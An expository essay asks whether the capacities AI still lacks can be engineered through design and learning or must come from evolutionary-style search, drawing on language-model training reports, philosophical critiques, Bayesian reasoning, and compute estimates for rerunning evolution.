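# Can the capacities AI still lack be designed, or must they be found by evolutionary-style search?

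## The question, its terms and the argument from past success

Engineers have built AI systems that recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and hold conversations. These systems still do badly, or cannot do at all, some things that people and animals can do, and researchers disagree about how machines might gain these abilities. Many expect that people can design the rest by choosing a suitable kind of system, training it on suitable data, and improving both through ordinary research. Others suspect that some abilities came from a very long evolutionary search, in which countless variants lived or died, and that no designer can shorten that search by much. A third view is that no algorithm can supply the missing abilities, whether it is designed or found by search.

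If design is enough, developing the capacities AI still lacks depends on the kind of research effort and money that companies already spend. If some of those capacities require a search on anything like evolution's scale, progress could stall at a point we couldn't predict from recent successes.

A capacity is something a mind can do across many situations, such as recognising objects or learning from a single example. A high score on one test may indicate a capacity, or only skill at that test.

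### Design, learning and trial in one language model

Design means people choose the parts of a system, such as its architecture, training goal and learning rule, because they expect them to work. Learning means the system adjusts its own parameters from data or experience under a fixed rule. Evolutionary-style search means making many variants, scoring each one as a whole, keeping the best and varying them again, without computing why they did well. Current language models come from a mixture of these methods.

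*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the Russian company Yandex built a language model in about six months. The model has 80 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes.

People chose the outline of the model. They chose a neural network, which is layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections, and a layout that uses only about 3 billion of the 80 billion parameters for any one token (a word or a piece of one). They chose the usual training goal for such models, predicting the next token of a text. For the main stage of training, they chose 17.5 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and machine-written exercises.

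Gradient descent then set the weights, which started out as random numbers. Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. Each step of training computes the gradient, ∇L(w), which lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then replaces w with

w − η∇L(w),

where the learning rate η controls the size of the step. In practice, as Sejnowski (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, explains, engineers average the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step. Yandex used a variant, Muon, that reshapes the update before applying it.

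This kind of learning differs from evolutionary-style search because it uses the gradient. The gradient contains a separate number for each of the model's 80 billion weights, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. Scoring a randomly altered copy of the model would yield only one number, without showing which alterations had helped.

The team settled much of what remained by trial. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, it replaced one memory mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, with another, Kimi Delta Attention. The loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so the team kept the new mechanism. It also kept an extra scaling parameter in another component because scores were better with it, but offered only a tentative explanation.

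The team used a formula to choose the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model reads before each update), but the procedure also involved a good deal of trial and error. The team trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters at various settings, fitted a surface to the resulting losses and took the lowest point as its prediction of the best settings. To check the prediction, it tried half the predicted batch size with a recalculated learning rate. That run should not have done better if the predicted batch size was near the best, but its average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 64.44% against 63.98%, with significant gains on ten benchmarks, a drop on one and no clear difference on 48. Part of the problem was the text used to measure loss. When the team ranked models by their loss on held-out training text, the ranking agreed with the benchmark ranking only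 42% of the time, against 87 to 94% for validation texts chosen for the purpose. The team could not tell which of those validation texts was best, so it averaged the predictions from several.

Small trials can also be misleading. Several ways of rewriting factual web pages improved scores in the team's short experiments, but the gains were no longer statistically significant when the team combined the methods or used them in longer runs.

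Other developers work in a similar way. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI based development decisions on small models and ran the later training stages several times with different learning rates. For one middle stage, they trained two copies in parallel, merged them and used evaluations to decide which version to keep. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports choosing a data mixture by training a small model on 100 billion tokens of each candidate and comparing the learning curves.

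It is hard to establish how much the industry relies on trial and error. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on openly released models, recommends that developers publish a comparison with and without each new part, or say that they ran none, and state when a result comes from a single run. The report on the Mistral 7B model presents two attention techniques as main features but gives no such comparison for either. When developers omit this information, outsiders cannot tell how many variants were discarded before the published one.

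### How much is left to search, and at which level

The answer to "design or search?" can therefore differ between levels of the same system. A better question for each level is how many possibilities people leave open and what determines the choice among them.

This is easier to see as two nested loops. Let *a* stand for everything that someone fixes before training begins: architecture, training goal, learning rule and data. The inner loop is training, the learning within one learner's life, which turns *a* into a finished set of weights, w(*a*). The outer loop searches for an *a* whose finished learner scores well. In an animal species, the genome plays roughly the part of *a*, generations of selection make up the outer loop, and each animal's own learning is the inner loop. The outer loop gives the learner an inductive bias, which is a disposition to favor some conclusions over others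 before it has seen enough data to decide between them.

Alan Turing suggested an early version of this picture in 1950. As Mitchell (2021) recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's, which would leave the rest to an inner loop of teaching. She also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. If Moravec is right, writing the child's mind would be most of the work of building an adult one.

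An outer loop is expensive because each candidate needs its own inner loop. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. A thousand full-size candidates would cost $2.75 billion. The number of candidates also grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no choices give just over a million combinations. Developers get round this by testing on small models and by testing one choice at a time, so that twenty choices need only twenty comparisons. Both shortcuts assume that effects carry over, from small models to large ones and from one combination to another, but Yandex's gains vanished instead of carrying over.

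Engineers' trials also differ from evolution's in where the variants come from. Mutation is blind, whereas Yandex tried a new attention mechanism because other researchers had given reasons to think it would help. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which automated proposers suggest changes to a training recipe, but only within limits that people set beforehand. Those limits are a library of 40 mechanisms, each with a hypothesis, supporting evidence and a range of permitted settings, and a fixed model size, data and training budget.

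| | People fix | Trial and selection picks | Learning sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system of the 1980s | The rules themselves | Little | Nothing |
| Yandex's language model | Type of network, training goal, sources of data | Attention mechanism, learning rate, batch size, treatment of data | 80 billion weights |
| Automated recipe search | 40 mechanisms, model size, data, budget | Combination of mechanisms and their settings | The weights |
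| Animal evolution | Nothing | The genome | What each animal learns in its life |

The dispute, then, is about how far down the table engineers will have to go. Hardly anyone now proposes to write out a mind as rules or thinks that a laboratory must evolve one starting from bacteria.

### The argument from past success

Much of the confidence that engineers can stay in the upper part of that table rests on an inference from what they have already done:

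1. Engineers obtained vision and language through design and learning, with no search on evolution's scale.
2. Vision and language are representative of the capacities that machines still lack.
3. The same methods, or the same kind of research, will extend to those capacities.

If all of that holds, engineers can obtain the remaining capacities too, without repeating evolution's search.

People seldom write the argument out in full, but a 2016 remark by Andrew Ng comes close. Ng helped pioneer deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Mitchell quotes his view that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Ng is generalizing from a run of successes, mostly in perception, to a rule about mental tasks in general.

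The claim that past success will extend to the capacities AI still lacks has a strong reading, on which today's methods are enough, and a weaker one, on which the same sort of research will produce whatever new methods are needed. Sejnowski holds something like the weaker view. He calls deep learning a foundation for general intelligence but expects that major breakthroughs will still be necessary, and he points out that many tasks lack the large labelled datasets on which translation and image recognition depended. He takes human reasoning as a proof of principle that large systems of networks can plan and decide. Gary Marcus argued against the strong reading in *Deep Learning* (2018), saying that deep learning then had no general way to generalise outside the range of its training data, so the field also needed other kinds of solution. The weaker reading is easier to believe but much harder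 to test, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the breakthrough has not come yet.

The premise that engineers have obtained vision and language is less secure than it looks, because the evidence comes largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Mitchell describes shortcut learning, in which a system picks up statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason and then fails when the situation changes. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that correct answers on benchmarks are no evidence of general intelligence, because there are many ways to reach them. This seems too strong. A correct answer is evidence for a capacity to the extent that a system without the capacity would probably have got it wrong, and testers can make it harder to succeed without the capacity.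 Yandex's team, for example, removed from its training text any overlaps it found with its school and university test questions, which blocks memorised answers but not subtler shortcuts.

### Trees, moons and easy functions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to the inference from one success to the next. He called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy, as Mitchell quotes him, is to suppose that work on computer intelligence has been inching along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey can keep gaining height until it reaches the top of the tree, but measuring its height would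 not show that climbing is the wrong method. Dreyfus thought that the equivalent limit for AI was common sense, the mass of ordinary understanding that people bring to any situation.

The analogy proves that an inference of this form can fail, but a critic who says this one fails needs some reason to think that the missing capacities cannot be reached by the methods behind past successes. Dreyfus made a similar point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where he complained about another critic who wanted to end British funding for AI research simply because past predictions had disappointed. Anyone who argues that way, Dreyfus wrote, is open to the reply that better programs may be about to arrive. He claimed to have done more, by finding a pattern in the failures and explaining why they came at the points where they did. Optimists should meet the same standard, since a list of successes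 supports their case better when they can explain why those problems were solved.

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche has offered such an account, and it does not support the optimists. He distinguishes two ways to build a system that spots a dog in a photograph. One is to represent knowledge about dogs and reason with it. The other is curve-fitting, which uses examples to estimate a function that takes pixels as input and gives "dog" as output. Any behaviour corresponds to some function from inputs to outputs, but for many behaviours the function might be far too large to write down or learn. In his view, the successes of the 2010s showed that certain tasks in perception and language correspond to functions compact enough to fit in a neural network and easy enough to estimate from the available data, so researchers learned more about those problems than about the method. He adds that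 the standard of success had also dropped, since early researchers wanted a translator that understood the text, while web users are happy with the gist.

If Darwiche is right, vision and language look more like the capacities that happened to suit curve-fitting than a representative sample of what the mind can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet made the related point that AI's successes had been narrow, perhaps because researchers could define the goal precisely and measure progress towards it only in narrow settings.

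Darwiche and Chollet wrote before the current language models, and more functions have turned out to be learnable than the examples of the time suggested. Yandex's model, which is far from the largest, solves 96.7% of the problems in the AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, in at least one of 32 attempts. Their suspicion still holds up fairly well. Mathematics and programming have enormous written records, and a computer can check an answer in either with very little computation. They therefore resemble vision and language in the respects that Darwiche and Chollet thought important.

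### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the argument can answer that vision and language were also once things machines could not do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, held that "easy things are hard", and when Mitchell explained the point in 2021, her first examples of the hardest challenges for machines were looking at the world and making sense of it, and carrying on a conversation. A critic in 2021 could have cited conversation as a counter-example to the argument, but five years later conversation with a machine is routine.

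Confident claims that some method cannot work have a poor record too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. A year later, Papert himself made a similar mistake. He and Minsky ended *Perceptrons*, their study of what single-layer neural networks can and cannot represent, by doubting that anyone would find a way to train networks with several layers, a type that now includes every large language model. Sejnowski recounts that many researchers took the doubt as final and left the field, but that he and Geoffrey Hinton showed in the 1980s that such training was possible.

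Moravec's remark about a billion years of experience also supports the defenders, though he may not have intended it to. He regarded deliberate reasoning as a thin, recent layer over much older sensory and motor skills. Object recognition was not among the last capacities AI acquired, though it should have been if a long evolutionary history made a capacity impossible to engineer.

A capacity that no machine yet has may be missing for ordinary reasons, so its absence doesn't show that it is impossible. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) placed natural, artificial and hybrid systems on maps of possible kinds of cognition and found large empty regions. They attribute these to accidents of evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of present design. For the simplest systems, those without neurons, they state explicitly that an empty region is not an impossible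 one.

The reply refutes the claim that machines cannot do something because they never have. It does less to show that vision and language are representative, because it covers only the capacities that people called impossible and engineers later obtained, and leaves out those that people called impossible and that are still missing. Optimists have not been better judges. Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. On the whole, the record suggests that nobody has been good at predicting which capacities are hard, which is a reason to look for more direct evidence.

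### What a success or a failure can show

An example with invented numbers helps identify that evidence. Under hypothesis A, general methods of the kind engineers used for vision and language can produce most capacities. Under hypothesis B, those methods can produce only capacities for which recorded data is abundant and performance is easy to score. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5.

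Success in vision and language is likely under both, say 0.9. People had already put vast numbers of pictures and documents online, and a program can score a guess at the next word instantly. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds of A to B = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1.

The odds stay even. The success was real, and it does nothing to separate the two hypotheses.

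The success was still evidence against a third hypothesis, C, on which general methods achieve nothing important. If success in vision and language had a probability of only 0.1 under C, and the three hypotheses start at a third each, C drops to about 0.05 while A and B each rise to about 0.47. Something like C was a respectable opinion in the 1970s, and the defenders are entitled to say that events have refuted it. But their argument needs A, and the success raised the probability of B by the same amount.

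Now suppose that engineers attempt a capacity that has left no ready-made record, so that they must first gather or generate the data themselves. They make a serious effort, and they fail. Under A this is a surprise, with a probability of 0.3. Under B it is what one would expect, at 0.9. From even odds between A and B,

P(A | failure) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

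If they had succeeded, the same calculation with 0.7 and 0.1 would have raised the probability of A to 0.875. With these numbers, one attempt at such a capacity changes the odds more, whether it succeeds or fails, than any number of further successes that A and B make equally likely.

The result depends heavily on the 0.3 likelihood of failure under A. If the robot in the experiment had hands too clumsy for any method to succeed, failure was likely under A as well. If that likelihood was 0.8, the probability of A falls only to 0.47. If nobody really tried, failure was near certain under both hypotheses, and the probability of A does not change. A second failure would lower the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.1, but only if its causes were independent of the first's; a second failure caused by the same clumsy hands would add little evidence.

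The sum also leaves out evolutionary-style search. B is compatible with both the view that people will design a new method for the remaining capacities and the view that only search will find one. The present methods are about as likely to fail on either view, so their failure would not be evidence for one over the other.

### Four tests for a counter-case

A capacity counts as a counter-case here if its history should lower confidence in the argument from past success. The example suggests what to ask about a possible counter-case.

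1. Is the capacity real and measurable? Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", his phrase for labels such as UNDERSTAND that programmers attach to pieces of code which do no such thing. Mitchell applies the phrase to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". A critic can make the same mistake in reverse and declare machines to lack something that nobody can define well enough to test.

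2. Have engineers tried at a scale comparable to vision and language? For those two, the effort now includes training runs on trillions of tokens and months of work by large teams. A few small academic projects that came to nothing would be weak evidence. Multilayer networks made little progress in the 1970s mainly because few people were working on them.

3. Can missing data, sensors or hardware explain the failure? An arm that is too slow for ping-pong reveals a problem with motors. Data needs more care, since hypothesis B is itself about data. If engineers could collect the relevant experience and have not, the failure says little about their methods. If they have given a machine as much experience as an animal gets, and of the same kind, and the machine still fails where the animal succeeds, then missing data is no longer an excuse.

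4. Has search succeeded where design failed? This calls for a capacity that designed systems did not reach and that evolutionary-style search did, with broadly similar computing power and data on both sides.

Machine vision around 1970 is an example of how the tests apply. The capacity was real and anyone could measure it, but missing hardware was enough to explain why machines lacked it. Sejnowski notes that an IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s, performed 12,000 multiplications a second, while a Samsung phone of the 2010s performs 34 billion operations a second. Vision would therefore not have qualified as a counter-case, and later events showed that excluding it would have been right.

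A capacity that passes the first three tests weakens the argument from past success, but it does not support search in particular. The remedy might equally be a better design that nobody has thought of, and someone who believes that no algorithm will work can cite the same failure. Only passing the fourth test is evidence for search over design. A capacity does not pass that test just because evolution produced it, since evolution also produced vision and language, and engineers found another way to produce those.

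## What evolution's success shows, and what its search cost

Evolution is the only search that has produced a mind, and several writers have argued from its success that engineers will succeed too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Hans Moravec's version, which compares intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly long before people built aircraft. Moravec thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should make engineers equally confident that they would soon build intelligence.

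The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the argument more formally:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The first premise counts against the idea that some capacities are beyond any physical mechanism, since a brain is a physical mechanism. It is weaker evidence against the idea that no algorithm can supply those capacities, because someone who doubts that a computer can reproduce what neurons do can accept the first premise and reject the second. The words "before long" are also a weak point. People throughout history knew from watching birds that flight was possible, but they had no idea when they would achieve it.

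### Two arguments from the same fact

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that are easy to run together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

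Evolutionary algorithms are programs that carry out evolutionary-style search. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises but replaces the others with the claim that people will soon be able to run these programs fast enough to match all the relevant selection in our ancestry within a human timescale. If so, they could obtain a mind by repeating the process, even if nobody understood the result.

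Intelligence is "non-hard" if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with something like people. In the contrasting case, called Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ends up with something like people.

Both arguments need the second premise. The argument from problem difficulty also needs engineers to be good at finding solutions, and it gives no reason to think that they are. If engineers can solve problems that blind search never could, the argument is superfluous, because it hardly matters whether intelligence was easy to evolve. If they are poor at problems of this kind, evolution's success gives little reason to expect them to succeed. The argument is useful only between these extremes, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that the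 evidence about engineers has to come from elsewhere. The obvious source is the record of what engineers have already built, including systems for vision and language. The argument from past success relies on the same record, so the argument from problem difficulty gives it little independent support.

The record of engineers compared with evolution in other fields is mixed. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution has enormous populations and vast amounts of time, but mutation explores only nearby changes. People have smaller populations and less time, but they have theories and can plan. If intelligent search is usually much faster than evolution, the difficulty of evolving something is an upper bound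 on the difficulty of engineering it.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) cites a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human technologies were typically 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. The comparison covers finished products, not how long each search took, but it suggests that engineers seldom match evolution's efficiency. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a plan for a more systematic study of how long engineers took to match evolution at about thirty tasks, such as hovering, sticking to things and pumping blood, but it reports no results.

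### The price of running it again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't depend on how clever engineers are, but the search it relies on would require a great deal of computing. Computer scientists measure computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. They describe a training run by its total FLOP and a machine by its FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems. They leave out the chemistry of cells, which may have taken up much of evolution's search, because computers run on electricity and don't need it. They count neurons instead of animals because most of the computation would go into running each candidate's brain to test it.

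Insects dominate the neuron count. The world has about 10¹⁹ of them, and giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect this total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million, and a model that divides the neuron into many compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more again, or up to about 10¹⁰. Going the other way, a model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only 1 to 10 FLOP per second for each neuron. To fit a billion years into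 one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life. The cheapest and dearest neurons therefore give

10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP per second

10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small, so the calculations here use 10³⁴. Multiplying by the roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP with the neuron model that needs the least compute and 3 × 10⁵¹ with the one that needs the most.

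Cotra reached a similar figure while trying to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world economy, would become affordable. She compared the computation needed with several biological quantities. For the "evolution anchor", she supposed that training such a system would take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, over about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds). Her median estimate was 10⁴¹ FLOP.

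The two totals differ by a factor of only three, but this agreement depends on how much computation a neuron is assumed to need. Cotra's total implies about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at one time, which matches what Shulman and Bostrom get with the neuron model that needs the least computation. Their most demanding model would raise that figure by a factor of ten billion. Other writers give different figures for Cotra's quantity. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper bound, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵.

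All of these figures far exceed the computation used to train AI today. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may exist, since Epoch's estimate covers only those that outsiders have enough information about. The lower evolutionary total is about 6 × 10¹⁴ times Grok 4's.

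With a gap this large, evolution's success can't meet the fourth test for a counter-case, which asks for similar computing power on both sides.

### How long the gap would take to close

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the number of years y needed to close the gap would satisfy

5^y = 6.3 × 10¹⁴, so y ≈ 21.

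Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives anything from 19 to 25 years.

Shulman and Bostrom were much more pessimistic in 2012. The fastest supercomputer then performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, which is about 1.4-fold growth a year. They concluded that a century of such progress would not be enough. Most of the difference arises because their growth rate covered only better computers, whereas AI companies have also bought far more chips and run them for longer.

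This makes 21 years look like a poor forecast. If computers still improved 1.4-fold a year, spending and running time would have to supply another factor of about 3.5 every year. Over 21 years that compounds to a several-hundred-billion-fold increase, which is more than anyone could fund. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Closing the gap would take about a century with better computers alone, at the 2012 rate.

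The answer therefore depends mostly on how much of evolution's work a programmer could skip, and there is reason to think it is a lot. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, and bigger brains were often selected against because they used too much energy or took too long to mature. In very dangerous places, animals died before they could benefit from learning. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it could get stuck on a design that was better than similar designs but far from the best. A programmer could avoid some of this waste by selecting directly for problem-solving, with tests that gradually get harder.

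Shulman and Bostrom couldn't put a number on the savings, which for all they knew might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Here is how each would change the total, with the years again calculated from Grok 4's run at fivefold growth.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Total FLOP, cheapest neurons | Years | Total FLOP, dearest neurons | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |
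| 5 | 3 × 10³⁶ | 14 | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 28 |
| 10 | 3 × 10³¹ | 7 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 |
| 25 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

The range is too wide to support a forecast. At the low end, the Samsung phone that Sejnowski used as an example, which performs 34 billion operations a second, could repeat the evolution of intelligence in about eleven days. That seems absurd, which is a reason to doubt that a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude goes together with the lowest estimate of computation per neuron. With the highest estimate, the same reduction would bring the total to slightly less than the computation in Grok 4's training run, which is harder to dismiss.

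These totals also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A sceptic might say that general intelligence evolves only in an environment as rich as the real one. Simulating such an environment down to its particles is infeasible, and letting robots evolve in the real world could take millions of years because they couldn't run faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom think this is too pessimistic. An artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might well work better than a copy of nature, and a good test of a candidate might need far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. Both points are plausible, but Shulman and Bostrom don't estimate how much computation either would save.

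### Evolution or a lifetime

Cotra herself doubted that the evolution anchor was the right comparison. It assumes that existing knowledge of how to design and train networks saves almost no computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells.

She also considered a much smaller quantity, which she called the lifetime anchor. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, then growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the lifetime anchor assumes the learning rule does most of the work of making an intelligence (the inner loop), while the evolution anchor assumes most of the work is finding the initial structure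 and the learning rule (the outer loop). If people can design a learner as good as a newborn child, they need only enough compute for one run of the inner loop. Otherwise, they may need an amount between the two anchors.

Grok 4's training run used about 500 times Cotra's lifetime figure, and nobody claims that the model can do everything an adult mind can. This doesn't refute the lifetime anchor, because Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than children. Evolution, for example, may have given babies a head start, perhaps an intuitive grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Allowing for such differences, she put the anchor's median at about 1,000 times the lifetime figure, or 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail of higher values. She still thought this was unlikely to be enough.

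*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with the years that followed and finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and later data put it at about 200%. This faster progress is encouraging for design because people achieved it through ordinary research. But it is weak evidence about how much computation evolutionary search would need, since these algorithms mostly train networks by gradient descent.

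### An outcome that every observer would see

The estimates so far cover the evolution of one planet. If Hard Intelligence is true, a programmer who faithfully reran Earth's history would almost certainly get no intelligent animals, and no reduction in the table would offset the need to try 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. Both versions of the evolutionary argument therefore need some reason to believe that Hard Intelligence is false.

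The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it was likely to, because every evolved intelligent observer will find that intelligence arose on their own planet, whether it arises on most planets or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This bias, which arises because only those who exist can gather evidence, is called an observation selection effect. Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. We could exist to look for sonar even if it had never evolved. If it were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find no animal that had it, so finding it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

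Philosophers have not settled how to correct for it, and the two leading rules give opposite answers. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

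The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers like you, which philosophers call your reference class. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in either case is in a room and wondering about the coin. Under heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. Under tails, only 1% are. The discovery therefore favours heads by 100 to 1:

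P(heads | room 1 to 10) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

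| | Probability of heads before you learn your room | After you learn that it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that was hard or not. The observation has probability 1 in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that intelligence is hard to evolve, just as in the earlier example about vision and language.

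Under the Self-Indication Assumption, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable relative to Hard Intelligence, because it produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers. Even other evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would hardly make a difference. But the assumption does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we live on an old planet and see no neighbouring civilisations. If intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer civilisations would start as late as ours, and if it were common nearby, another civilisation might have colonised the Earth before we evolved.

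Anyone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption can conclude that intelligence was not hard to evolve. But the same assumption implies that if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you should become certain that you live in one. A rule that settles such large factual questions with almost no evidence is at least suspicious, so it seems better to ask what the evidence supports without it.

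### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Selection effects guarantee that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that it also evolved independently in other branches of the tree of life. If it did, that is evidence that it was not a fluke. Biologists call the independent appearance of similar traits convergent evolution.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. But octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive others that might steal it. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out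 of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

The evidence works by elimination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of intelligence being extremely hard to evolve is 0.5, and that if it is, the difficulty lies in exactly one of four stretches of history, each equally likely:

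- the origin of life and of complex cells
- the first nervous systems
- the development from those to animals as clever as crows
- the development from such animals to humans

Each stretch then has a 0.125 probability of being the extremely difficult one. If the repeated evolution of clever animals rules out the third stretch, the chance of extreme difficulty falls from 0.5 to 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43.

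That is a modest change, but engineers can ignore the first stretch because they don't need to evolve a cell to build a computer. For the stretches that matter to them, the chance of extreme difficulty falls from 0.375 to about 0.29. That 0.29 is divided equally between the first nervous systems and the final development into humans.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution even about the third stretch. A crow may behave like a clever mammal but have a brain that works quite differently. If that brain's design can't be extended to human-level intelligence, knowing that it evolved easily is of little use, just as a program that plays superb chess may be no help with anything else.

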